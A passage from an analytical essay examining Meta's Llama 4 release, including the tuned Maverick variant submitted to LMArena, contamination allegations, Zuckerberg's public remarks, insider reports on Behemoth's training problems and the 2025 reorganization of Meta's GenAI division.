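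Luck can't explain the gap in the last row. If the public Maverick was about average for the batch, the true ratings of the 27 variants would need a standard deviation of more than 70 points for the best of them to finish that far ahead. Variants that far apart would have to be very different models, so Meta must have tuned some of them to please voters much more than others. A score gained through tuning doesn't fall as more votes arrive, because voters really do like the answers, and it misleads people only when the company releases a different model.

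Private testing can also help with the tuning, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt that visitors send to it. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on mixtures with 0, 30 and 70 percent Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the copies beat Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the Arena data didn't help there. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed list of prompts, unlike the real leaderboard, so the gain on the leaderboard may be larger or smaller. The pattern resembles Maverick's, but there is no evidence that Meta trained on prompts from LMArena.

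LMArena has since promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. It also said that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. The rule would have applied to Meta, which tested 27. Willison was disappointed by LMArena's first reply to the paper, which said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. He thought this ignored the main problem, which is that a company able to test dozens of models and hide all but the best has a strong incentive to game the system. In an interview that Willison excerpted on 1 May, Zuckerberg complained that such leaderboards are often skewed toward things ordinary users don't do.

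### Test questions in the training data

The most damaging accusation came from an anonymous post the day after the release. The poster claimed to have worked on Llama 4 and alleged that the team had trained the model on benchmark test questions. That would be much worse than submitting a more conversational version to a chat contest, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

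The post, as Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduces it, offers little that anyone could check. Its author claimed to have submitted a resignation, wanted to be left out of the technical report, and had "heard" that Meta's vice president of AI resigned for the same reason. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* takes the vice president to be Joelle Pineau. But Pineau ran FAIR, which didn't build Llama 4, and the post gives only hearsay about her motives.

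Al-Dahle denied the charge the next day, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his word doesn't settle the matter. Still, he flatly rejected a specific claim, while Meta never denied using the experimental version. When Fortune (2026) covered one of Meta's newer models in July 2026, it still quoted both the accusation and the denial, and reported no new evidence for either.

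Comparing scores on old, public tests with scores on unusual ones is more useful than running the same tests again, because a model that had memorized the answers would simply repeat them. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the public version at 73 percent on the hardest problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, against 50 percent for Meta's model of July 2024. On SimpleBench, which consists of trick questions about everyday situations, the score rose only from 23 to 28 percent. Leaked test questions could produce that pattern, but so could a lot of extra training in mathematics, which is normal practice for developers. Maverick scored 4 percent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 0 percent on those of ARC-AGI-2, the same as an OpenAI model from the same month. These results don't point to cheating, but they don't rule it out either.

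### Was it more than one benchmark?

The Decoder paraphrases LeCun as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. The public record confirms this in one sense, since Meta used Experimental Maverick for LMArena and presumably the ordinary version for its other Maverick results. The claim is therefore true even if LMArena was the only benchmark where Meta did anything questionable.

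If the stronger reading is right and the team picked a flattering version for several tests, the public models should do clearly worse than Meta advertised when others test them. On standard tests they mostly held up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combined seven of them into an index, on which Maverick scored 49, one point behind GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Meta had said that Maverick beat GPT-4o, so the result was a little disappointing but not a scandal. Scout scored 36 at first. Then Artificial Analysis began to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A", which it had been marking as wrong, and Scout rose to 43 and Maverick to 50. Because a change in marking alone could add seven points, not every low score from that week should be read as a sign of fraud. Epoch AI ranks Maverick 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time of release, which is respectable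 but far below second place.

The public models did much worse on long texts. Fiction.live tests whether a model can follow a complicated story, including who knows what and when. With 120,000 tokens of text, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6 percent right, Maverick 28.1 and Scout 15.6, according to The Decoder. Scout's result is very poor for a model that Meta had advertised as able to handle 10 million tokens. But Meta had based that claim on easier tests, mainly finding planted facts, so the result suggests that Meta exaggerated what the released model could do, not that it had tested a different one.

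Meta also chose favorable comparisons. Its announcement named three rivals that Behemoth had beaten, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Behemoth fell behind OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies choose comparisons this way at almost every launch, and someone as blunt as LeCun might call it fudging, but it is unrelated to swapping models.

The only hint of similar behaviour elsewhere is the 16 private variants on the image leaderboard. They show that Meta was testing there too, but nothing suggests that it advertised a score from one of them. If GenAI did choose special versions for other benchmarks, the proof would be in Meta's internal test records or in the memory of the engineers who ran the tests.

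## What Zuckerberg said in public

LeCun claimed that Zuckerberg was upset, lost confidence in everyone involved, and sidelined GenAI for that reason. Zuckerberg has talked about Llama 4 and the reorganization in interviews, a memo to staff and calls with investors. In his reported remarks he never sounds angry with the people who built the model. He eventually said that Meta's AI work had been on the wrong course, which comes close to LeCun's point about confidence, but he never gave the benchmark affair as a reason for the reorganization.

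### The Patel interview

Zuckerberg gave his fullest answer about Llama 4 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, which came out on 29 April 2025. Willison took Zuckerberg's complaint about leaderboards from this interview. They probably spoke in the second half of April, because Patel said Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, and the downloadable version had joined the rankings only around 12 April. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI and the Evolution* already knew of the conversation on Monday 28 April. Zuckerberg therefore had between a few days and three weeks to absorb the LMArena story before he spoke to Patel.

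Zuckerberg told Patel he was "pretty happy with the first set of Llama 4 releases" and that Scout and Maverick were among the most intelligent models for their price. He was excited about Behemoth, which he expected to be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier". He also promised a smaller Llama 4 and a reasoning model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers.

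Patel objected that Maverick ranked low and that comparable models from OpenAI and Google were beating it on major benchmarks. Zuckerberg replied that people using a consumer product would rather have a good answer in half a second than a better one in half a minute. He also said that many benchmarks are "quite easily gameable" and gave Meta as an example. It had been "relatively easy for our team", he said, to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of the Arena. The version Meta released, which he called "the pure model", had no such tuning and so ranked lower.

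Zuckerberg's account is accurate, but he left out that Meta had put the tuned version's score in its launch announcement, and Patel didn't bring it up. Anyone hearing the story for the first time would have thought it was an experiment that exposed a flaw in the leaderboard.

Taken at face value, the answer means that the affair hadn't bothered Zuckerberg much. Patel had mentioned only Maverick's rank, and Zuckerberg raised the tuned version himself. He blamed the test and not the team. He also had a consistent argument for caring little about leaderboards, namely that Meta judges its models by how much people value its assistant, Meta AI. (Patel pointed out that nobody can compare other companies' models that way. Zuckerberg thought Meta might be able to.)

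But Zuckerberg was also promoting Llama that week. The interview came out on Tuesday, the day of LlamaCon, Meta's conference for developers, and Meta reported its earnings on Wednesday. He could hardly have told developers to build on Llama while saying he no longer trusted the people who made it, so his cheerfulness is almost no evidence of what he thought.

A memo Zuckerberg sent to staff two months later, on 30 June, is more revealing. He wrote that he had "spent the past few months" meeting people inside and outside Meta to put together a new group to build its next models. He was probably already looking for that group when he spoke to Patel, or about to start, so it seems unlikely that he was simply happy with Llama 4. The timing is also a slight problem for LeCun's account, because "the past few months" could reach back to March, before the release. In that case the benchmark affair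 can't have started the search, though it may have made it more urgent.

Zuckerberg may have meant what he said about the leaderboard but been diplomatic about the model. He could have thought both the LMArena dispute and the test itself were silly, and still have worried that Maverick was losing to its competitors. That would fit the broad reading of LeCun's words, in which Zuckerberg lost confidence over the whole release and not just the scores.

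Zuckerberg came closest to admitting a mistake when he said that optimizing too much for such tests "has led us astray". He presented this as a lesson Meta had learned over the past year while trying to build its models around its own products. If so, GenAI made a leaderboard version of Maverick when he was already steering away from leaderboards, and he had good reason to be annoyed. But the lesson may also have become much clearer to him after LMArena complained.

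### Whether he knew about the tuned version

When Zuckerberg talked to Patel, he knew that a tuned version existed, that it ranked far above the released model, and why. He could have read all of that in the press. Only his remark that the tuning was easy sounds like inside knowledge, and it may have been a guess or a way of making the matter seem trivial. Meta appears to have tested 27 private variants, which suggests the tuning took some effort.

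We can't tell from this whether he knew before 5 April. According to Quartz, The New York Times reported that nobody had briefed him. His answer to Patel is equally compatible with that report and with his having known all along.

Whether Zuckerberg knew beforehand matters for LeCun's story. If he found out from the press, he had an obvious reason to distrust whoever had kept it from him. If he knew and let it through, he would have been one of "everyone who was involved", and any anger afterwards was about the embarrassment or the weak model.

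### The memo and the summer of 2025

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs on 30 June in an internal memo, which Fortune (2025) printed in full. He must have expected it to leak. Goldman (2025) reported on it the same day in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*.

Zuckerberg criticized nobody when he announced the new group. He wrote that he was "excited about the progress we have planned for Llama 4.1 and 4.2" and that Meta was committed to building more of these models. The new group would work "in parallel" on the next generation, "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". He said he was acting because superintelligence, AI that surpasses people, was "coming into sight".

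The memo still contains an unflattering judgement of the existing work. In April Zuckerberg had expected Behemoth to put Meta roughly at the frontier. By the end of June he expected a different group to get there in a year or so, and he didn't mention Behemoth. He listed eleven newly hired researchers with their achievements and called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation", but did not name Al-Dahle. He said he would ask "several people across the AI org" to join the new lab, which presumably meant that most would not be asked.

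On 15 July the journalist Jessica Lessin asked Zuckerberg about Llama 4 on TITV, a new video show from The Information. According to Siegler's rather sarcastic account in *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, Zuckerberg replied that the rest of the field had been "accelerating" and "moving faster". He thus placed the trouble outside Meta, but he also conceded that Meta had fallen behind, since everyone else was working in the same accelerating field.

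Two weeks later, on 30 July, Zuckerberg published a letter about his idea of "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He discussed what the technology should be for but not what had gone wrong at Meta. In the passage most relevant to Llama, he warned that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The same day, an analyst asked whether his thinking on open source had changed. He answered that it hadn't particularly, because Meta had never released everything. He seems to like presenting a change of direction as continuity, which is worth remembering when he praises plans for Llama 4.1.

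The analyst had asked the question on a call with investors, transcribed in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Zuckerberg said on the call that Meta was "making good progress towards Llama 4.1 and 4.2". He also praised Llama 4 because some teams had adapted it to build agents that help improve Facebook's algorithm, which he called "a fairly profound thing". Both remarks probably had some truth in them, since executives can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But Meta seems never to have released Llama 4.1 or 4.2.

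Two questions on the call gave Zuckerberg a chance to talk about what had gone wrong. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked what he had learned that explained the changes in hiring. Zuckerberg answered that AI was progressing at the fast end of people's expectations, which made an elite team and large amounts of computing power more valuable. Ron Josey of Citi asked how the next models would help Meta AI, "particularly with Behemoth coming online at some point". Zuckerberg declined to discuss the roadmap in detail and talked about moving from Llama 4 to Llama 4.1. Three months earlier, he had spoken enthusiastically about Behemoth unprompted.

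On the call, he also gave his fullest explanation for the new lab. He had become "a little bit more convinced" that small teams of exceptional people do the best frontier research. He said many hundreds or thousands of engineers can usefully work on Instagram or the advertising system because each can test a small change without understanding the whole. For superintelligence, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head".

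The small-team theory is a serious alternative to LeCun's explanation. If Zuckerberg believed it, he might have taken the most advanced models away from a large product organization even if Llama 4 had done well. But the theory explains only the new group's size, not why he built it around outsiders at enormous expense when he could have picked a few dozen of GenAI's best engineers. He also called the new group "talent-dense", which was unflattering to the people he already had. So both the theory and a loss of confidence may have influenced him, and he had good reason to mention only the theory in public.

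### "Not on the trajectory"

Zuckerberg was franker in September 2025, when he told Alex Heath that he had started the new lab because he hadn't felt that Meta was "on the trajectory that we needed to be at the frontier" (Sources, *I saw Meta's new AI lab*). He added that every company goes through such periods.

Of Zuckerberg's statements from that year, this one best supports LeCun's account. He gives dissatisfaction with Meta's own progress, which was largely GenAI's, as the reason for the change. But he was talking about the program's trajectory, not about whether he trusted the team. A chief executive can decide that a program is heading for third place without thinking that anyone in it behaved badly.

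Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*, quotes Zuckerberg from another interview that week calling TBD Lab "a group science project" with no deadlines from above. "Me setting a deadline for them isn't going to help," he said. The lack of deadlines looks like a lesson from Llama 4, since LeCun blamed that model's weakness partly on pressure from Zuckerberg to work faster, but Zuckerberg didn't connect the two. Zuckerberg also compared the team to a boat in which one person not "pulling their weight" does great harm, more than in most other parts of the company. Someone who thinks this way would be quick to leave people out of such a team, even if they hadn't cheated on anything.

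### After LeCun's interview

Zuckerberg doesn't seem to have answered LeCun. Benzinga asked Meta for comment on the interview in January 2026 and got no immediate response.

Zuckerberg spoke to investors on 28 January, less than four weeks after LeCun's account appeared. In his opening remarks, transcribed in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), he mentioned neither LeCun nor Llama. "In '25 we rebuilt the foundations of our AI program," he said. When an analyst asked how the new division was doing, he said he was "very pleased with the quality of the team" and thought it the most talent-dense research effort in the industry. His remark about rebuilding the foundations implied criticism of the old program, but he said nothing there about the people who had run it.

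On 29 April 2026, exactly a year after the Patel interview came out, Zuckerberg discussed Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta had just released. He called it "a very significant validation of the effort" and said, according to Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), that his product teams were "now really unlocked" because "we now have a very strong model". Until then they had been building prototypes on Meta's older models or on models rented from other companies. He had told Patel that Meta trained its own models so that it could build exactly what it wanted, but by his later account, Llama 4 hadn't been good enough for that.

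Meta's leaders found the failure easier to discuss once they had a replacement. In July 2026 Bosworth talked about what had gone wrong with Llama 4 in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. In September Zuckerberg promoted a new personal agent on Heath's podcast, where he "admitted Llama 4 went off course", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. That wording is the outlet's, but it is close to what he had said about Meta's trajectory a year before, and far from "pretty happy".

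### How much his words can tell us

Zuckerberg would probably have avoided criticizing the GenAI team in public in the spring and summer of 2025 whether or not he trusted it. He needed its engineers to maintain the models behind an assistant with a billion monthly users, and his rivals would have been glad to hire the good ones. He was also recruiting, and researchers with several offers may hesitate to work for someone who berates his staff in public. The fact that he didn't publicly blame the team is therefore very weak evidence against LeCun's account.

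The reasons he did give also made him look far-sighted. He said that superintelligence was near and that he had learned how great research teams work. If he had said that he was reorganizing because his last model flopped and its makers presented a score misleadingly, he would have had to explain why he was paying so little attention. His admission to Heath that Meta was off course was less flattering, so it deserves more weight, although by September it also helped to justify the huge sums he was spending on new people.

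Zuckerberg's public statements show fairly clearly that by the end of June 2025 he had stopped expecting the existing program to reach the frontier. They can't show what he thought of particular people. He may have blamed those who sent Experimental Maverick to LMArena, or he may have concluded only that GenAI couldn't build a leading model. Finding out which would require asking people who heard him discuss it inside Meta.

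## What unnamed insiders told reporters

From May 2025 onwards, people who knew what Meta's leaders thought of Llama 4 spoke anonymously to reporters. Most of the stories came out before LeCun's interview. They support his claim that Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people who built the model, but give much less support to his explanation for it, because the insiders complained mainly about weak models and hardly mentioned the misleading scores.

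### Executives blame the team for Behemoth

The Wall Street Journal reported on 15 May 2025, less than six weeks after the Llama 4 release, that Meta was delaying Behemoth. Meta had internally planned to launch the model at its April developer conference, then in June, and was now aiming for fall or later. The article, also published as Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), cited "people familiar with the matter". They said that engineers were struggling to improve the model and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release. Engineers and researchers also worried that it wouldn't match Meta's public claims about it.

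The Journal reported that senior executives were "frustrated at the performance of the team that built the Llama 4 models" and blamed that team for the lack of progress on Behemoth. Meta was therefore considering significant changes to the management of its AI product group, GenAI. This is the closest early report to LeCun's "lost confidence", because it describes executives who were unhappy with the people as well as the product. But the reporters didn't name the executives, so readers can't tell whether Zuckerberg was among them.

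The sources were right about the management changes. Twelve days later Cox sent staff the memo, seen by Axios, that split GenAI.

The Journal's reporters mentioned the leaderboard only near the end, as background, and none of their sources linked it to the executives' frustration. If the leaderboard affair had been the main grievance in May, a source would probably have said so, because the reporters knew about it and had sources who were passing on complaints about the team. A misleading score would also have been among the strongest complaints available to an executive who wanted to blame GenAI.

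### Zuckerberg starts recruiting

On 10 June, Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg wanted a new team of about 50 people and would recruit most of them himself, citing people familiar with his plans, according to Fox Business' *Meta's Zuckerberg aiming to dominate AI race with recruiting push*. Valinsky wrote in a summary for CNN, *Mark Zuckerberg is reportedly recruiting a team to build a ‘superintelligence’*, that Zuckerberg was so frustrated with Meta's AI work that he was meeting candidates at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. He and other executives discussed candidates in a WhatsApp group called "Recruiting Party".

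Citing Bloomberg, The Decoder's *Zuckerberg forms elite AI team to catch up with competitors* attributes the new team to Zuckerberg's dissatisfaction with Llama 4, which had fallen well behind its rivals. People at Meta had criticized the model as overambitious and underperforming, and Behemoth's delay made matters worse. The Decoder also mentions the questionable scores from the LMArena version, but it doesn't credit that sentence to Bloomberg as it does the ones before and after, so it may have added the point itself. Campus Technology's *Meta Forms 'Superintelligence Group' to Pursue Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retold the same June reports and cited only the model's weak performance and usage and Behemoth's delay, which makes it a little more likely that The Decoder added the benchmark remark.

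Zuckerberg's memo to staff was vague about timing. Bloomberg's report, according to The Decoder, placed the meetings at his homes "in recent weeks", so most of them probably took place in May and early June, when he already knew about both the leaderboard and Behemoth.

The New York Times came closest to LeCun's version that month. According to Quartz, the Times's sources described Zuckerberg as frustrated by failing releases such as Llama 4. Quartz added that researchers had largely decided that Meta designed the model to look more advanced than it was, which is more or less LeCun's accusation. But Quartz doesn't say that Zuckerberg shared the researchers' opinion or acted on it.

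### Cox loses GenAI

CNBC's Jonathan Vanian reported in *From Llamas to Avocados* (9 December 2025) that the Llama 4 "flub" was a significant catalyst in Zuckerberg's change of strategy and had led to a major shake-up. His sources, who weren't authorized to speak about the matter, told him that Cox, a 20-year veteran of the company, no longer oversaw the AI division after the "botched release".

Vanian didn't say when Cox lost the division, but other reports narrow it down. Cox was still reorganizing Meta's AI staff on 27 May, and by 30 June Fortune (2025) was describing Wang as the leader of all of Meta's AI efforts. Zuckerberg must have made the change, at least in practice, between those dates.

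LeCun claims that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. Cox was the executive responsible for GenAI, so Zuckerberg's decision to take AI away from him fits that claim well. But hiring Wang to run AI would have led to the same change, whatever Zuckerberg thought of Cox. Cox also kept his post, and in December 2025 he and Bosworth were pressing for Wang's team to concentrate on using Instagram and Facebook data to help train Meta's new model, according to Sherwood News's account of New York Times reporting. Zuckerberg evidently still wanted him among Meta's leaders.

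It is unclear from the Journal's story whether Cox was one of the frustrated executives it describes. If he was, he blamed the Llama 4 team in May and then lost authority over it within weeks. Otherwise, the people who blamed the team probably blamed him too.

### What the Financial Times added after LeCun spoke

In June 2026 the Financial Times published *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*, Hannah Murphy's article on Wang's first year at Meta. Murphy had interviewed current and former Meta employees and associates of Wang. She wrote that Zuckerberg recruited Wang after a series of setbacks, "culminating in the disappointing reception to the Llama 4 model", and as concern grew inside Meta that rivals were pulling further ahead.

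She didn't mention the benchmark affair or adopt LeCun's explanation, even though her own newspaper had published it five months earlier. Perhaps nobody she interviewed confirmed it, or she saw no need to repeat it in an article about Wang. It would be a mistake to read much into the omission.

Murphy's sources also said that Meta's new researchers kept some of the old team's work, which complicates the idea that Zuckerberg wrote all of it off. TBD Lab tried to build an entirely new codebase for training models, but ran into difficulties and ended up making Muse Spark partly from Meta's existing infrastructure, including code and datasets associated with Llama 4. When Wang later suggested that his team had developed the model "from scratch", some people at Meta were annoyed on the Llama team's behalf.

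| Report | Unnamed sources | Who was dissatisfied, and with what | Benchmark affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, 15 May 2025 | People familiar with the matter and with executives' views | Senior executives, with the Llama 4 team and Behemoth's lack of progress | Background only |
| Bloomberg, 10 June 2025 (retold by The Decoder) | People familiar with Zuckerberg's plans | Zuckerberg, with Llama 4's performance | Possibly The Decoder's addition |
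| The New York Times, June 2025 (retold by Quartz) | Not described | Zuckerberg, with failing releases such as Llama 4 | Close, but as researchers' opinion |
| CNBC, 9 December 2025 | People not authorized to speak | Zuckerberg, by implication, with a "botched release" | Not named |
| Financial Times, June 2026 | Current and former employees, associates of Wang | People inside Meta, with Llama 4's reception and rivals' lead | Not named |

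No source in these reports says that Zuckerberg acted because of the scores. The shorter accounts published before Meta's results in July 2025 also cited only the model's weakness. Reuters described Llama 4's "underwhelming performance" in a story carried by The Star, *Meta's year of bold 'superintelligence' bets unlikely to pump profits* (2025), and Newsio (2025) repeated CNBC's phrase "lukewarm developer response".

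These phrases are vague enough to cover the cause LeCun gives. A "botched release" could easily include a public row about a leaderboard, and the row must have contributed to the "disappointing reception". At most, the reports imply that his cause was one part of a larger failure.

### The late switch to a mixture of experts

In July 2025, CNBC's *Meta's AI spending spree is Wall Street's focus in second-quarter earnings* gave a more specific explanation of that failure. People familiar with the matter traced Llama 4's troubles to January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong and cheap open model with a mixture-of-experts design. Every earlier Llama was a dense model, in which each token passes through the whole network instead of just a few experts.

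R1 caught Meta off guard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* that the company set up four "war rooms" of engineers to respond to DeepSeek. According to the CNBC passages Siegler quotes in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, executives thought they now saw how to build cheaper models of this kind and perhaps leapfrog OpenAI. Meta had originally planned to make Llama 4 a dense model, partly to support better voice recognition, and some GenAI staff wanted to keep that plan. The executives' side won, and the result disappointed developers who had just wanted a better Llama 3, which would have been easier to adapt to their products.

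A team that changes its basic design a few months before a launch has little time to find out what works, and this could account for both the weak models and the untidy release. The dates are very tight, though. Fewer than eleven weeks separated R1 from Llama 4. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips and over 30 trillion tokens, with 288 billion active parameters. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

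6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations

At a plausible 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the run would take about 47 days without interruptions. Meta could just about have started it after R1 and finished most of it by April, but that would have left only about four weeks to design the model, test the design at small scale, and train Scout and Maverick. It seems more likely that Meta already had some mixture-of-experts work under way and that R1 settled an argument inside the company. The switch may have been less sudden than CNBC's sources made it sound.

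It also doesn't explain well why Zuckerberg lost confidence in GenAI. In this version, executives made the decision and some of the staff opposed it, so he would have been blaming people for a plan they had advised against. Chief executives sometimes do that, but a GenAI engineer who had opposed the plan would also have a motive to tell reporters this story. The story is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's complaint that GenAI stuck to safe ideas, unless copying DeepSeek counts as safe.

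### What went wrong with Behemoth

The most technical diagnosis came from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, in July 2025. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, blamed four things for the failed training run: the way Behemoth handled long texts, the way it assigned tokens to experts, poor data, and poor coordination. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster who interviewed Zuckerberg.)

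Behemoth split long texts into fixed blocks to save memory. In most of its layers, the first token of each block had no access to anything before it. A model's reasoning often runs past the end of a block, so the design probably hurt reasoning, the ability Meta most needed to add. The newsletter's analysts believe Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed this.

The other design problem concerned the experts. Usually a component called the router picks the best experts for each token, and some experts become too popular while others learn little. Meta began with the reverse arrangement, in which each expert takes the N tokens that suit it best:

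N = K × T / E

Here T is the number of tokens in a batch, E is the number of experts, and K is the average number of experts per token. With 128,000 tokens, Behemoth's 16 experts and K = 1, each expert gets exactly 8,000 tokens, and the chips share the work evenly. But when the model answers a question, it produces one token at a time, so its experts have very few tokens to choose from. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run, and the model was clearly worse than one trained with it from the start.

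Meta also switched mid-run from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own crawler, and struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates.

If this is right, Behemoth's delay and Llama 4's weakness were largely one problem. Scout and Maverick were trained partly to imitate Behemoth, so its faults limited them too. The delay would still have hurt GenAI more than the two smaller models did. Zuckerberg could treat a mediocre Maverick as a stopgap while he expected Behemoth to reach the frontier, but once Behemoth stalled, GenAI had nothing else to offer him. Of the proposed causes, this one has the best direct evidence, since the Journal's sources connected the executives' anger to the stall and GenAI's split followed within two weeks.

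GenAI could at first point to similar trouble at other labs. The Journal noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus were also late, and quoted Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University, who said that progress was "quite small across all the labs". That defence no longer held by December 2025, when CNBC reported that Google's Gemini 3 had drawn solid reviews and that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their models again, while Behemoth was still unreleased.

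### Divided management

Patel and colleagues also blamed GenAI's leaders. They wrote that the team had competing research directions and nobody with the authority to decide between them, and that engineers added some features to the model without first testing each one separately. This is consistent with CNBC's account of the quarrel over the dense design, and with Bosworth's on-the-record remark, quoted by Gairola, that Llama 4 "didn't have a point of view". LeCun's complaint about GenAI's caution is related, although caution is different from indecision.

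Bad management, unlike a weak model alone, explains why Zuckerberg changed the leaders and not just the plan. If he thought GenAI had good engineers but nobody to choose between their ideas, it made sense to bring in Wang, take the division from Cox and keep much of the old code. The evidence is thin, however. Patel and colleagues introduce their technical list with "we believe" and don't identify who told them about the leadership. It is also easy to find people who say, after a failure, that nobody was in charge.

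### Could the scores still have been the reason?

Zuckerberg could plan around a model that ranked 32nd as long as his staff told him so. But if The New York Times was right that nobody had briefed him about the tuned version, he learned in April that he couldn't trust GenAI's numbers. A few weeks later he needed the same people to tell him how Behemoth was doing. Meta had already advertised it as better than GPT-4.5, and its own engineers doubted that it would live up to that claim. He may well have seen both episodes as part of a habit of making models look better than they were. That would be a good reason to hire new leaders from outside the company. Reporters could easily have missed it, because while hundreds of people at Meta must have known that Behemoth was late, only a handful would have heard Zuckerberg say that he felt misled.

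This is plausible, but it requires that whoever told the Journal about the executives' complaints left out the most damaging one. Other causes were also at work before April. Patel and colleagues think Zuckerberg's real wake-up call came when DeepSeek overtook Meta among open-weight models, before anyone saw Llama 4's scores.

Most of what the insiders described would probably have happened even if Meta had reported its scores impeccably, given the same weak models and the same delay. If Maverick had been excellent and Behemoth on time, it is hard to imagine Zuckerberg spending $14.3 billion and breaking up GenAI because Meta had sent LMArena a special version. The affair may have determined how harshly he judged particular people, which would make LeCun's "And so" partly true.

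### How independent the reports are

Many of the articles on this subject repeat other outlets' reporting. Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) and Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, both repeated the Journal's story within a day. Quartz and Campus Technology combined the Journal's reporting with Bloomberg's. The original reporting came from five newsrooms with their own sources, plus SemiAnalysis. Those sources may not be independent, since one executive can brief several reporters, and anyone who spoke to CNBC in December had had months to read the earlier stories.

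Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* returned to the subject on 10 December 2025. According to The Decoder, its sources said that Meta's open-source approach had lost support internally after Llama 4's disappointing performance. Reporting six months earlier had given much the same diagnosis, which makes it slightly more credible, though some of the same people may have been sources for both.

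LeCun could have been a source for some of this. The Journal reported that FAIR had made the first Llama and that a different team had developed the later ones, a point LeCun made publicly six months afterwards. But any researcher at FAIR would have been glad to tell a reporter that, and the reporters could also have worked it out for themselves. He declined to comment to CNBC in December, which makes him an unlikely source for that story. The coverage could also have influenced his account, since he had presumably read it before he sat down with Heikkilä. His agreement with the earlier reports therefore adds less confirmation than a fresh witness would, and those reports can't confirm his further claim that the scores were the cause.

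Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't allow for their motives. An executive had reason to blame the Llama 4 team, a GenAI engineer had reason to blame the executives who imposed a new design, and Wang's associates had reason to make the old organization look hopeless. Each of these stories appears somewhere in the coverage, and readers would probably discount some of them heavily if they knew who had told each one. Phrases like "people familiar with their views" make this worse because they could describe the executives themselves, their assistants or someone who had heard about a meeting.

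Readers can at least check what the sources said about plans. The Journal's sources correctly expected management changes at GenAI, and Bloomberg's correctly expected Wang to lead the new group. In December, CNBC's sources said that Meta's next model had slipped from the end of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, while a spokesperson said there had been "no meaningful timing changes". Muse Spark, which seems to be that model, came out in April 2026, later than even the insiders had predicted. Sources this well informed about schedules probably attended the relevant meetings, but Zuckerberg may not have explained there why he had lost confidence in the team.

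## What happened to the GenAI organization

LeCun's claim that Zuckerberg "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" is easier to check than his claims about Zuckerberg's mood, because Meta's executives announced each change in a memo and most of the memos leaked. The memos show that the people who built Llama lost control of Meta's main models within five months of the Llama 4 release. However, "entire" is an overstatement, because much of GenAI's product staff seems to have continued doing similar work.

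"Sidelined" here means losing the main model program, leadership posts or authority, not being dismissed. Meta announced no layoffs with the reorganizations of May and August 2025.

| Date (2025) | Who held the main models | Who led them | Meta's stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 27 May | GenAI | Al-Dahle | |
| 27 May | AGI Foundations | Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel | More ownership for each team, faster products |
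| 30 June | AGI Foundations (Llama 4.1 and 4.2) and a new lab (the next generation) | Wang, over both | Superintelligence "coming into sight" |
| 19 August | TBD Lab | Wang | To "accelerate" the work on superintelligence |
| 22 October (job cuts) | TBD Lab | Wang | Less bureaucracy, quicker decisions |

### The split in May

In a memo of 27 May, Cox divided GenAI in two. Axios, which saw the memo, reported that Connor Hayes would run the AI products team, responsible for the Meta AI assistant, AI Studio and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would lead AGI Foundations, which would handle Llama and the work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. Frenkel had been a vice president in GenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Reorganizes GenAI Team to Accelerate Product Rollouts*.

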